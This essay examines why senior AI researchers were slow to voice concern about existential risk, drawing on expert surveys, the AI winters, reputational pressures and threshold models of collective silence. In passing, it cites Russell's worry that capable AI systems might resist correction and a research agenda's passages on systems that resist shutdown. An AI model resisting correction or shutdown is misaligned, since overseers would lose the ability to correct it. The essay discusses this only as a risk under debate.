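The best evidence of when senior researchers as a group expected superintelligence comes from Oren Etzioni, who collected it to argue against Bostrom. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked the fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty (41%) replied.

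| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results that September in *MIT Technology Review*, under a headline denying that the experts considered superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He reasoned that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so the 92.5% who chose one of the last two answers could not be worried.

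Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. Russell, one of the 80, had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no danger. Bostrom would have given a similar answer, since he thought the dates in his own surveys were, if anything, too early. Dafoe and Russell added that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change, and that he could as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

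Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's figures agreed with the survey he was attacking. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median estimate across all the groups surveyed was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that, among the 100 most cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied put the even-odds date more than 25 years away, and more than half gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. A good many eminent researchers therefore had both long timelines and substantial worries.

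In a response on 2 November, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that everyone agreed on using data to judge the risks of AI, and that his article had offered some. On their remaining differences, he wrote that "time will tell". He did not explain why a danger more than 25 years away should count as no danger. But he told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a time frame of 50 or 100 years or more, and objected only to treating it as urgent.

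Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case in this exchange. Etzioni's third category covers every date from 2041 onward, so a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 gave the same answer as one who expected it in 2900. His results do establish that very few senior people expected it soon, as the long-timelines explanation requires. But he did not ask whether they were worried or, if not, whether this belief was the reason.

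The 20 fellows who answered "never" rejected the premise rather than expecting a long wait. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell complained that Stanford's 2016 report had also described superhuman robots as probably impossible. He thought this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly made this claim, and he suspected tribalism because the report gave no argument for it.

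Researchers' timelines for human-level AI were a poor guide to their concern. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, from December 2014, he said that he and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. Richard Sutton told The New Yorker in 2015 that there was a 25% chance of it by 2030, a short timeline by the standards of the day, but he did not become a campaigner for safety research. Tom Mitchell told the same reporter that he no longer felt, as he had 25 years earlier, that there were "gaping holes" in the field's understanding. He had signed the 2015 open letter, but he did not go on to warn the public about extinction.

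### Dates that depend on the question

The AI Impacts survey covered the wider field's expectations in more detail. Its organizers asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when they could do every occupation that well, which they called "full automation of labor". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the survey's three rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

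| Survey round | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates come from fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. Zhang and colleagues got a similar figure in their 2019 survey when they asked about machines that could do almost all the tasks people do now. The median answer was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025).

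An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in every round, respondents expected machines to reach the second milestone, doing every occupation, more than 60 years after the first. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One difference is that respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers before answering the question about all occupations. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not.

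A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. The organizers asked half the respondents to name the year by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance by particular years. In 2016 they meant to ask the second group about 10, 20 and 50 years, but a typing error changed 50 to 40 in the question about every task. AI Impacts reports that people who named a year gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance, while people asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%. In 2023 the same change of wording moved the date for a 50% chance from 17 years away to 34.

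Together, the two effects can change an estimate by a factor of 1,000. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task within 20 years, but a 0.01% chance that it could do every occupation.

Differences in wording don't explain the drop between 2022 and 2023, because the organizers used very similar questions in both years. Even with the wording that produced later forecasts, researchers in 2023 predicted a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. But the effect of wording does suggest that "decades or centuries away" was a vague impression, which most researchers had never had to turn into a number. Two professors with the same expectations could have told a journalist "forty years" and "more than a century", depending on what the journalist asked.

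The respondents were mostly junior, and they may also have been more optimistic about AI's potential than people who declined to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cautions that such surveys may over-represent optimists.

If they do, the researchers who stayed away probably expected human-level AI later still.

### How much a distant risk matters

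A long timeline makes a danger less pressing, and the 2016 medians give a rough idea of how much less. The chance of machines doing every task within 40 years was 30%, and the chance of an extremely bad outcome, if such machines ever exist, was 5%. Multiplying the two gives

0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

A 1.5% chance is about 1 in 67. If "extremely bad" meant that everyone died, that chance would mean an expected loss of about 110 million lives in a world of 7.5 billion people. The 40-year horizon cuts the 5% by more than two thirds, but the remaining risk is far too large to ignore if one believes the estimate.

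The figure is only an illustration, because multiplying two medians does not give the view of a typical respondent. For example, three researchers might put the chance of such machines within 40 years at 5%, 30% and 80%, and the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, 1% and 40% respectively. The medians are again 30% and 5%, and their product is 1.5%. But the researchers' own products are 0.25%, 0.3% and 32%, so the median researcher puts the risk at 0.3%, and the average is nearly 11%.

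The multiplication also assumes that the outcome does not depend on when the machines arrive. Machines that arrived early, before anyone had prepared, might well be more dangerous than later ones. The product also depends on how the question was worded. Respondents who considered occupations gave full automation a 3% chance within 50 years, which would lower the product to 0.15%.

If human-level AI is hundreds or thousands of years away, as Ng thought, the risk over the next 40 years is close to zero, so his lack of interest makes sense. A lack of interest is much harder to explain with the dates that most researchers gave.

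### Whether to start early

Russell answered Ng directly in a 2019 article. He argued that the right time to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he reasoned, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also offered a different Mars comparison, a plan to move the human race there without considering what anyone would breathe.

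The asteroid comparison makes Russell's case look somewhat stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the date, the size of the object and the physics of deflecting it, while AI researchers in 2019 knew nothing so definite. Ng's comparison also has a weakness, because crowding on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, leaving time to respond. Russell worried that AI systems might resist correction once they were capable enough, in which case it could be too late to act by the time there were clear signs of trouble.

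Muehlhauser did not think that human-level AI was likely within 20 years. He still wanted work to begin in 2014, because he thought a good outcome would probably need several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change.

Suppose he was right, and preparation would take 30 years even if it started immediately, in 2016. Survey respondents who named years put the chance of machines doing every task at 10% within 15 years and 50% within 40. A straight line between those points gives 34% at 30 years. The other half of the respondents gave 10% within 20 years and 30% within 40, which works out at 20% at 30 years. On these estimates, there was a 20% to 34% chance that the machines would arrive before the preparations were complete. A researcher who looked only at the even-odds date of 2061 would have thought there were 15 years to spare.

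A serious objection to early safety work is that it might be wasted. Bengio recalled that he and his colleagues imagined human-level AI would be quite different from their own methods, which suggested that safety mechanisms for it would be hard to design. Someone who spent the 1990s making rule-based programs safe, for example, might have had little to offer the builders of large neural networks.

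Whether this objection justifies waiting depends on how unproductive early work is. Suppose the problem needs ten years of well-directed research, and researchers learn what the dangerous systems look like only five years before they arrive. If earlier work is a fifth as productive, researchers need 25 years of it to make up the other five, so they should start 30 years ahead. In that case, lower productivity is a reason to start sooner. Waiting makes sense only if early work is worth almost nothing, and researchers would then have to do ten years' work in five by hiring more people.

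Muehlhauser conceded that the problem might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research, or that the world might solve it when the danger drew near, as it had with ozone-depleting chemicals. Ng and Bengio both thought the danger was distant and, partly for that reason, that they could do nothing useful about it. Whether there was useful work to do before 2020 is a separate question, discussed below with the shortage of workable problems.

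Dafoe and Russell doubted that long timelines should be trusted this much. They cited Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time, who dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a leading expert can badly misjudge how far off a technology is. AI researchers could have replied that leading experts had also wrongly predicted that thinking machines were close.

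### What shorter timelines should change

Support for safety research did not grow most when expected timelines shortened most, which suggests that long timelines were not the main reason for the field's lack of urgency. According to Grace and colleagues, the share of survey respondents who wanted society to give this research higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to 68% in 2022, while the expected date for machines doing every task moved one year closer. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved 13 years closer and the share rose by two percentage points. Most of the rise since 2016 had happened by the 2019 survey, before the release of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

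The median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% in all three survey rounds. This is weaker evidence, because respondents answered on the assumption that the machines would exist, and a person can expect them sooner without expecting them to be more dangerous. Respondents' views on whether Russell's problem was worth working on now are a better test. More of them called the problem important in 2023 than in 2016, but even in 2023 they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

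These answers come from conference authors in general, and timelines may have mattered more to the senior researchers who cited them as a reason not to worry. If so, Hinton and Bengio should have revised their timelines before they changed their public positions, and colleagues who made the same revision should have moved in the same direction. Etzioni should also be open to persuasion. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post about one of his later articles, infers from that article that he would side with the alarmists if he expected superintelligence much sooner.

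LeCun's objection did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive, so shorter timelines gave him no reason to change his position. Long timelines also cannot explain the silence of anyone who, like Sutton, thought before 2020 that human-level AI might be only fifteen years away.

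## Memories of broken promises and lost funding in AI

AI researchers had good reason to distrust predictions that human-level AI would arrive soon, because leading members of their own field had made such predictions before. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years". Failed promises like this one helped cause the AI winters. Most full professors of AI in 2015 had worked through the last winter or trained under someone who had.

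The AI winters could have kept senior researchers quiet about existential risk. These researchers may have learned to discount every grand claim about AI, including claims about its dangers. They may also have learned to protect the field from anything that might cost it money again, such as public alarm.

### The Lighthill report

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the state of AI. He found that no part of the field had produced discoveries with the "major impact" that had been promised. The council published his report in 1973, and the government ended its support for AI research at most British universities.

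The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but objected to the ambition of uniting the two in a general science of machine intelligence. British researchers could reasonably conclude that work on general intelligence was the most likely to lose them a grant. Hinton was among those who trained in AI at Edinburgh.

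Haigh doubts that there was a wider winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. In his account, any slowdown hurt most at a few elite laboratories that depended on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which Congress had barred in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. But people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so the field came to remember those years as bad for AI as a whole. Those memories matter more than the membership figures for explaining how researchers behaved in 2015.

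### The warning of 1984 and the collapse that followed

Nobody disputes the second AI winter, which followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The most famous, XCON, worked out how to configure computers ordered from the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, cites estimates of about $1 billion of commercial investment in 1985 alone.

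In 1984, at the height of this boom, the AAAI conference held a panel on whether it would end badly. In the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale University described a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case, within five years military projects would fail, every start-up would collapse, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter".

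Drew McDermott thought his scenario unlikely, and others on the panel were more optimistic. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed XCON, argued that customers whose expectations proved too high would simply become better informed. Roger Schank, also of Yale, was gloomier. He told the audience that he had not done what he promised ten years earlier, when a colleague said he was promising too much and he answered that he could do it all in ten years.

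The pessimists turned out to be right. Companies that had bought expert systems to reduce their need for experts had to hire new ones to maintain the rules. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another Haigh column, published in Communications of the ACM, the Digital Equipment Corporation had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, and few other companies could afford anything similar. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987.

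Haigh reports in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that total attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point around 1999. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. In an online discussion in August 1992, one participant asked why *AI Magazine* carried almost no job advertisements. Desimone (1992) replied that large American companies had moved towards shorter-term research, and that many more people now had experience in AI.

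The AI winter was milder inside universities. Haigh has found no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which most hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the people who would be senior by 2015.

### Working under other names

Drew McDermott's prediction that researchers would stop calling their work AI also came true. Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia told the Knight Ridder reporter Robert Boyd in 2005 that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers", although he thought the field was recovering. In *Whither AI* (2005), Barbara Grosz recalls "continuing concern" about an AI winter between 1993 and 1995, when AAAI was trying to agree on a realistic account of what AI could contribute. Mackworth and Grosz both later sat on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

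The researchers who later led deep learning had a different experience, because much of the AI community had written them off before the winter began. Haigh quotes a leading 1983 textbook that dismissed learning programs based on random networks in two sentences, on the grounds that none had had "any degree of success". Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, even though a Bell Labs system that LeCun and Bengio had worked on was reading bank cheques commercially by 1996. Supporters of neural networks usually called the work machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because the winter had given "AI" a bad name and partly because symbolic researchers dominated the AI societies. When the organizer of Europe's main AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

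Hinton, Bengio and LeCun could have learned from this to promise little and rely on results on standard tests to persuade people. Or they could have learned that a confident consensus in AI can be wrong for decades, which ought to make a person more willing to consider an unpopular idea. The winters therefore explain the caution of the older AI establishment better than they explain the silence of these three.

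### Discounting grand claims

The claim that AI might overpower humanity assumes that AI will become extremely capable, so someone who has learned to disbelieve that assumption has little reason to spend much time on the claim. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave an example of this attitude on the 1984 panel. He recalled AI researchers who used to talk about cloning the human mind, which "used to get me really scared". He was afraid of the overclaiming, because it showed that people had mistaken big theories for strong ones.

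David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's, gives the fullest statement of this explanation in *Facing AI extinction*, an essay he published in *New Scientist* in April 2023, after ten years in the field. He had once assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying about extinction, but he came to believe that the main reasons were "cultural and historical". He writes that by 2012, several cycles of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers worked on particular tasks, such as driving, and had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, he argues, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant, although in his experience the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

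Krueger describes his colleagues from memory, and he wanted them to take the risk more seriously. But the narrowing he describes is well documented, and it began long before 2012. Haigh quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who complained in 1991 of "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and said that nobody talked any more about replicating the whole of human intelligence. Senator writes that after the crash, funders also tended to prefer specific applications to general approaches. A student who started in 1995 could have had a distinguished career without needing an opinion about human-level AI.

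The discount was reasonable up to a point. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success after *n* failures and no successes at 1/(*n* + 2). Suppose a researcher in 2015 had seen four predictions of human-level AI within 25 years fail. The rule gives a fifth a 1/6 chance, or about 17%. Multiplying this by 5%, the median estimate for the chance of an extremely bad outcome in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, gives about 0.8%, or 1 in 120.

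The rule treats the five predictions as equally likely to come true. A sceptic would object that it is generous to start by giving the first prediction even odds. But computers in 2015 were vastly faster than the ones Simon knew, so the fifth prediction was more plausible than the first. The failures justify much lower confidence in the next prediction, but under the rule it would take 98 failures to bring its chance down to 1%.

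The field's failed predictions also bear only on when human-level AI will arrive. Simon was wrong about a date, which doesn't tell us whether very capable systems would be safe. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) makes a related complaint about sceptics who point to the field's habit of overestimating what AI can do and become falsely confident that progress will be slow. Memories of these failures therefore largely explain why researchers expected human-level AI to be far off. Many researchers may never have worked out a timeline at all, because their training had made the question seem slightly foolish.

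### Protecting the field

A researcher with no doubts about Russell's argument might still have thought it unwise to repeat in public, because alarm could lead to another AI winter. It might bring regulation or funding cuts directly, or it might make AI sound more powerful than it was, so that funders later felt cheated.

Only the second route resembles what had happened before, because disappointment caused the earlier winters and public fear of AI had never cost the field its funding. Mitch Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, warned the 1984 panel that exaggerated fears were "the flip side" of exaggerated expectations and just as strong. He meant fears of surveillance, unemployment and a general loss of control over one's life. He recommended that AI researchers "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position as a community, as people expected physicists to do on arms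 control. Drew McDermott proposed disciplining the field and educating the public. The 2009 AAAI panel leaned towards McDermott's approach, and the education it favoured consisted largely of reassurance.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) has the most direct evidence that senior researchers worried about funding. Yampolskiy reports that after a paper on how somebody might deliberately design a dangerous AI was published, "some senior researchers" contacted its authors with concerns about how it would affect the development and funding of AI research. He also lists "Keep it Quiet" as a common objection to discussing the risk, on the grounds that talk of danger may jeopardize funding, invite regulation and bring on another AI winter.

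Yampolskiy does not name the senior researchers or say how many there were, and he is a committed advocate who calls the case for concern undeniable. The paper was also about malicious people rather than machines that escape control. Still, his account is plausible. Researchers who write privately to a paper's authors about funding are unlikely to give the same reason to a newspaper, so public statements would understate this motive if it was common.

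Russell saw the same defensiveness but explained it differently. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that objections from technical audiences include the suggestion that it is best not to mention the risks at all. He suspects colleagues who call superhuman AI impossible of tribalism, by which he means an instinct to "circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. He compares them to leading cancer biologists who announce that they have always known there will never be a cure. One of his examples of this defensiveness is Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents.

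He does not blame the winters for this, though a field that had lost its funding would naturally be quick to notice attacks. After the 1990s, most of the money was for speech recognition, vision and other specific tasks, so a professor could call human-level AI impossible without putting that money at risk. This makes it less strange that researchers might try to protect their budgets by telling the public that their life's work would never succeed.

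Russell also argues that silence is a poor way to protect a technology. Nuclear power lost public support because of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. From 1991 to 2010, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. If AI is similar, the people who point out hazards are the field's best protection. This argument is persuasive about a field's interests over fifty years, but a backlash against warnings would hurt researchers who were applying for grants in 2015, while an accident in 2050 would mostly affect their successors.

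### Optimism after 2012

Many researchers were more receptive to bold promises about AI than to warnings, so a dislike of bold claims alone does not explain their coolness towards the warnings. The open letter of January 2015, which Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed, suggested that AI might help to eradicate disease and poverty. That is at least as bold as anything Simon said, although the letter set no date. We would expect people who wanted to protect the field to accept such a large promise alongside the letter's much milder language about dangers.

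The comparison is not quite fair, because much of the optimism concerned particular tasks. A researcher could believe in safer cars and better diagnosis, where neural networks were improving, and still consider human-level AI a fantasy. Bengio had a low opinion of the systems of 2016, which made him sceptical of both promises and warnings. Ng doubted that existing algorithms would lead to human-level AI, even though he ran a large company's AI laboratory and had every reason to sound excited. Distrust of grand claims explains their views at least as well as fear of a backlash does. Etzioni's habit of answering warnings with a list of benefits looks more like an attempt to protect the field.

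The AI winters were still on people's minds at the end of the 2010s. In December 2019 the robotics researcher Eric Jang posted *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019) on his blog because he thought the 1984 transcript described the feelings of many AI researchers in 2019. The field was booming at the time. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) counts 27,396 people at six of the largest AI conferences in 2018. Attendance had grown by an average of 21% a year since 2011, nearly quadrupling.

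### What should happen when AI works

If researchers were discounting grand claims about AI, we would expect them to stop once AI systems could plainly do a wide range of difficult things. We would also expect those who changed their minds to say that the systems' abilities surprised them. Younger researchers, who saw neural networks succeed from the start of their careers, should have had less skepticism to overcome. Most of this would also happen if researchers had kept quiet only because they thought advanced AI was far off, so it is hard to tell from the later shift whether distrust of grand claims or long timelines explains their earlier silence.

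Fear for the field's funding is harder to test, because a richer field can more easily survive the loss of some grants but also has far more to lose. Senator puts corporate investment in AI in 2024 at more than $252 billion, which is over 80 times the estimate for 1985, even after adjusting for inflation. He warns that a disaster caused by careless deployment would almost certainly bring heavy regulation and dry up research funding.

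The AI funding boom was well under way by 2015, but very few senior machine learning academics backed concerns about existential risk over the next four years. If they had held back mainly for fear of losing funding, the boom should have made them more willing to back those concerns. Perhaps it was too soon for that fear to fade, since people worry most about a crash during a boom. McDermott gave his warning in 1984, when companies were competing to hire anybody with a few months' experience of AI.

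## The reputational cost of speaking up

A professor could take Russell's argument seriously, not worry about the field's funding, and still keep quiet because of what colleagues might think. Futurists, forum members and celebrities had made concern about existential risk famous, and a machine learning researcher who endorsed it risked looking like one of them.

This explanation works only if some researchers were more worried than they said publicly, as the anonymous surveys suggest. The most detailed account of what happened to someone who did speak up comes from David Krueger, who was then a student.

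### Guilt by association

Few people who hear a strange opinion have time to investigate it, and many judge it by who else holds it. This can hurt a sensible speaker. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 in every 1,000 professors have poor judgement, and that 30 of those 50 say publicly that AI might wipe out humanity, as do 29 of the 950 with sound judgement. A colleague who knows only that a professor has said this should put the chance that the professor has poor judgement at 30/59, or 51%, compared with 5% for a professor picked at random.

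If 285 of the sound professors said it, the figure would be 30/315, or just under 10%. The argument about AI is equally good or bad in both cases. Respected researchers who speak up can therefore greatly reduce the risk to others' reputations of doing the same, even if they convince nobody.

Many researchers associated the subject with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who popularized the "singularity", a moment when smarter-than-human machines would transform the world. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, Piatetsky (2014) asked LeCun how far AI would go in the long run and, immediately after, whether it would reach the singularity "as described by Ray Kurzweil". LeCun replied that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time".

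LeCun told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that, as far as he could tell, Kurzweil had "not contributed anything to the science of AI". He said that Kurzweil sold a lot of books but had never written a paper that taught anyone how to make progress in the field. LeCun also expected progress that looked exponential to run into physical, economic or social limits, and he was puzzled that the singularity was so popular in Silicon Valley.

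Eric Horvitz had gone further when The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) brought his AAAI panel to the general public. In a passage that Commonweal reprinted, he said that "technologists are replacing religion" and that their ideas resonated in some ways with the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven. Horvitz was describing the idea's appeal, which has no bearing on whether it is true. But a junior colleague who saw the organizer of the field's own panel on the subject compare it to the Rapture might well decide to avoid it.

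Most of the panelists had been sceptical that people would lose control of machines, but the newspaper ran a headline about scientists worrying and captioned a photograph of a robot that plugs itself in "Servant now, master later?" Researchers who wanted to say something careful about long-term risk could see that the press might make it sound alarmist.

The association with Kurzweil was also rather unfair, because he mostly predicted benefits, including longer lives and greater wealth. A researcher who feared extinction agreed with him about how capable machines would become, but not about the consequences. Other researchers were most likely to be embarrassed by the prediction about capabilities.

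Warnings from celebrities did little to lower this cost. Russell co-authored an article with Hawking and Tegmark in April 2014, and that October Musk said that "with AI, we are summoning the demon". Anyone who wanted to compare the concern to a religion could then quote Musk.

### Krueger's years in Montreal

Krueger believes he was the second person to go into AI largely because of the risk of human extinction. When he arrived at the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree, with Bengio as one of his supervisors, he did not know whether the experts had good reasons not to worry or were looking forward to AI replacing humanity. Writing in 2026, he recalled that most of them had not thought about it.

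The first time Krueger remembers the subject coming up was over drinks, when someone from the laboratory asked what would happen after superhuman AI. He said he thought it would "eat the earth". Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had any opinion on the matter.

The press coverage that followed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* annoyed nearly all the AI researchers Krueger knew. He thinks they engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people worried because they "read too much science fiction", and arguing that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. Bengio also went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger, and told his research group's mailing list about it.

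Krueger replied to the whole list that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He complained that the research agenda accompanying the 2015 open letter lacked urgency, and guessed that it had been toned down to win wider support. He quoted its passages on systems that would resist a shutdown, and told his colleagues that the study of such risks was quickly becoming "a reputable scientific field". The discussion drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

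Krueger says almost everyone he spoke to about the risk in this period mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering, though people became more polite from about 2016. At conferences he would tell strangers that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, and they would say that was cool and describe their own work on computer vision or some other topic. When he asked whether they were worried, they usually said not really. He compares this to how people change the subject to avoid hearing about a cult member's beliefs.

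Russell's concern should have shown that outsiders weren't the only ones worried. But the deep learning researchers around Krueger dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", their name for the approaches that dominated before machine learning. The label fitted poorly, because Russell's 2000 paper with Ng, on inferring people's objectives, was machine learning by any reasonable definition.

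Krueger is a single witness recalling events from up to thirteen years earlier, and he has campaigned on the subject ever since. His claim that Bengio sent round an article criticizing the open letter looks doubtful, because Bengio had signed the letter. In an email from the time, which he reproduces, Krueger objected that the article left out the darker passages in the research agenda. The article may therefore have presented the letter as milder than the newspapers had made it sound, without criticizing it.

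Bengio's recollections broadly support this account. He told Lovely in 2023 that he had first come across the idea about a decade earlier, around the time Krueger arrived, and that in machine learning it "was not a subject". He remembers not paying much attention to his student's worries, although the eleven emails suggest he paid more than he remembers. By August 2023 he was asking both sides not to ridicule each other's views as science fiction. In an open letter to AI company employees, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) admits that for a long time he "minimized the arguments" of colleagues who thought they were building something unsafe.

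Krueger's memories are good evidence that researchers laughed at the idea, but much weaker evidence that researchers secretly believed it. Those who kept quiet may never have thought about extinction. The laughter had also largely stopped by about 2016, at least in Krueger's hearing, but senior academics did not start coming forward in the next three or four years.

### What other people experienced

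Dan Hendrycks, who trained in machine learning at Berkeley and later became executive director of the Center for AI Safety, had a similar impression. Based on several years in the field, he still considered "safety" and "value alignment" toxic words in machine learning in 2022. People often derided talk of superintelligence as "not serious" or "science fiction". He thought "safety" was recovering because researchers had begun to connect it with reliability and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, two topics they respected.

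Senior researchers have left less testimony of this kind, so the evidence has to come from their careers. Sutton, Schmidhuber, McAllester and Legg had all said striking things about superhuman AI by 2015, and none of them became an outcast. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award. Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016 to work on the problem he had been warning about. These cases suggest that an established researcher could speak up without serious harm, but they probably make it look safer than it was for the average professor, because people who expected serious harm would have kept quiet.

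An *IEEE Spectrum* interviewer suggested to LeCun that pressure might also run in the opposite direction. He said researchers were often "extremely dismissive" of the singularity in private but much more temperate in public, and wondered whether this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun did not directly confirm or deny this. He answered that researchers have to be optimistic without overselling, and must be honest with their funders, employers, colleagues and themselves.

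If the interviewer was right, some researchers were hiding contempt rather than concern, and public statements made the field sound more open-minded than it was. But the singularity and existential risk are different ideas, so a researcher could despise Kurzweil's predictions and still privately find Russell's argument rather good. People also tend to confide in listeners they expect to agree with them, so a technology journalist would hear more of the scorn and someone like Hendrycks more of the fear.

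### Careers and standing

A doctoral student who spoke up could lose a career, because letters of recommendation, favourable reviews and eventually a job all depend on the opinion of a few senior people. Tenure protects a full professor from most of that, so a professor mainly risked losing the respect of colleagues.

If careers were the main concern, students should have been the quietest and tenured professors the most outspoken. Alexander's list of concerned researchers fits this in part, because Russell, McAllester and the other professors on it had secure positions. But hundreds of others with equally secure positions said nothing. In Montreal it was the student who wrote to the whole mailing list, and doing so did not end his career. He stayed on for a doctorate with Aaron Courville, one of Bengio's colleagues, and later joined the faculty at Cambridge.

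Tenure does not protect a professor's reputation. A professor's influence depends on whether colleagues trust his or her judgement, for instance about which students to hire or which research programmes deserve money, and the most eminent professors have the most trust to lose. They also tend to have a record of public remarks. Someone who has told reporters that the danger is science fiction has to admit a mistake before warning about it, and Bengio acknowledges that it is difficult to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others".

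Eminent people also partly decide what is embarrassing. When the head of a laboratory says that worried people have read too much science fiction, the students learn that disagreeing could damage their reputations. In Krueger's story, Bengio contributes to this pressure and does not appear to suffer from it. His long explanation of why he had not worried before 2023 does not mention fear of ridicule. So reputation probably explains the silence of an ordinary professor better than it explains the views of the three or four people whose opinion mattered most.

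### Ten researchers waiting for each other

Fear for one's reputation can keep a whole group silent even when everyone in it agrees. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the mechanism in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a potential riot as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. The economist Timur Kuran applied the idea to people who conceal their political opinions, and used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

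In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, everyone privately believes that existential risk deserves attention now, but each will say so only after a certain number of the others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first researcher speaks without waiting for anyone, and the second then joins in. The other eight never speak, because each needs at least three others to have spoken and only two have.

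If one of the 3s drops to 2, that researcher speaks, which makes three, so the other researcher with a threshold of 3 speaks too. That makes four, which is enough for the next person, and so on until all ten have spoken. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, and nobody has changed their mind about AI, but an observer counting public statements would report that support had risen from 20% to 100%.

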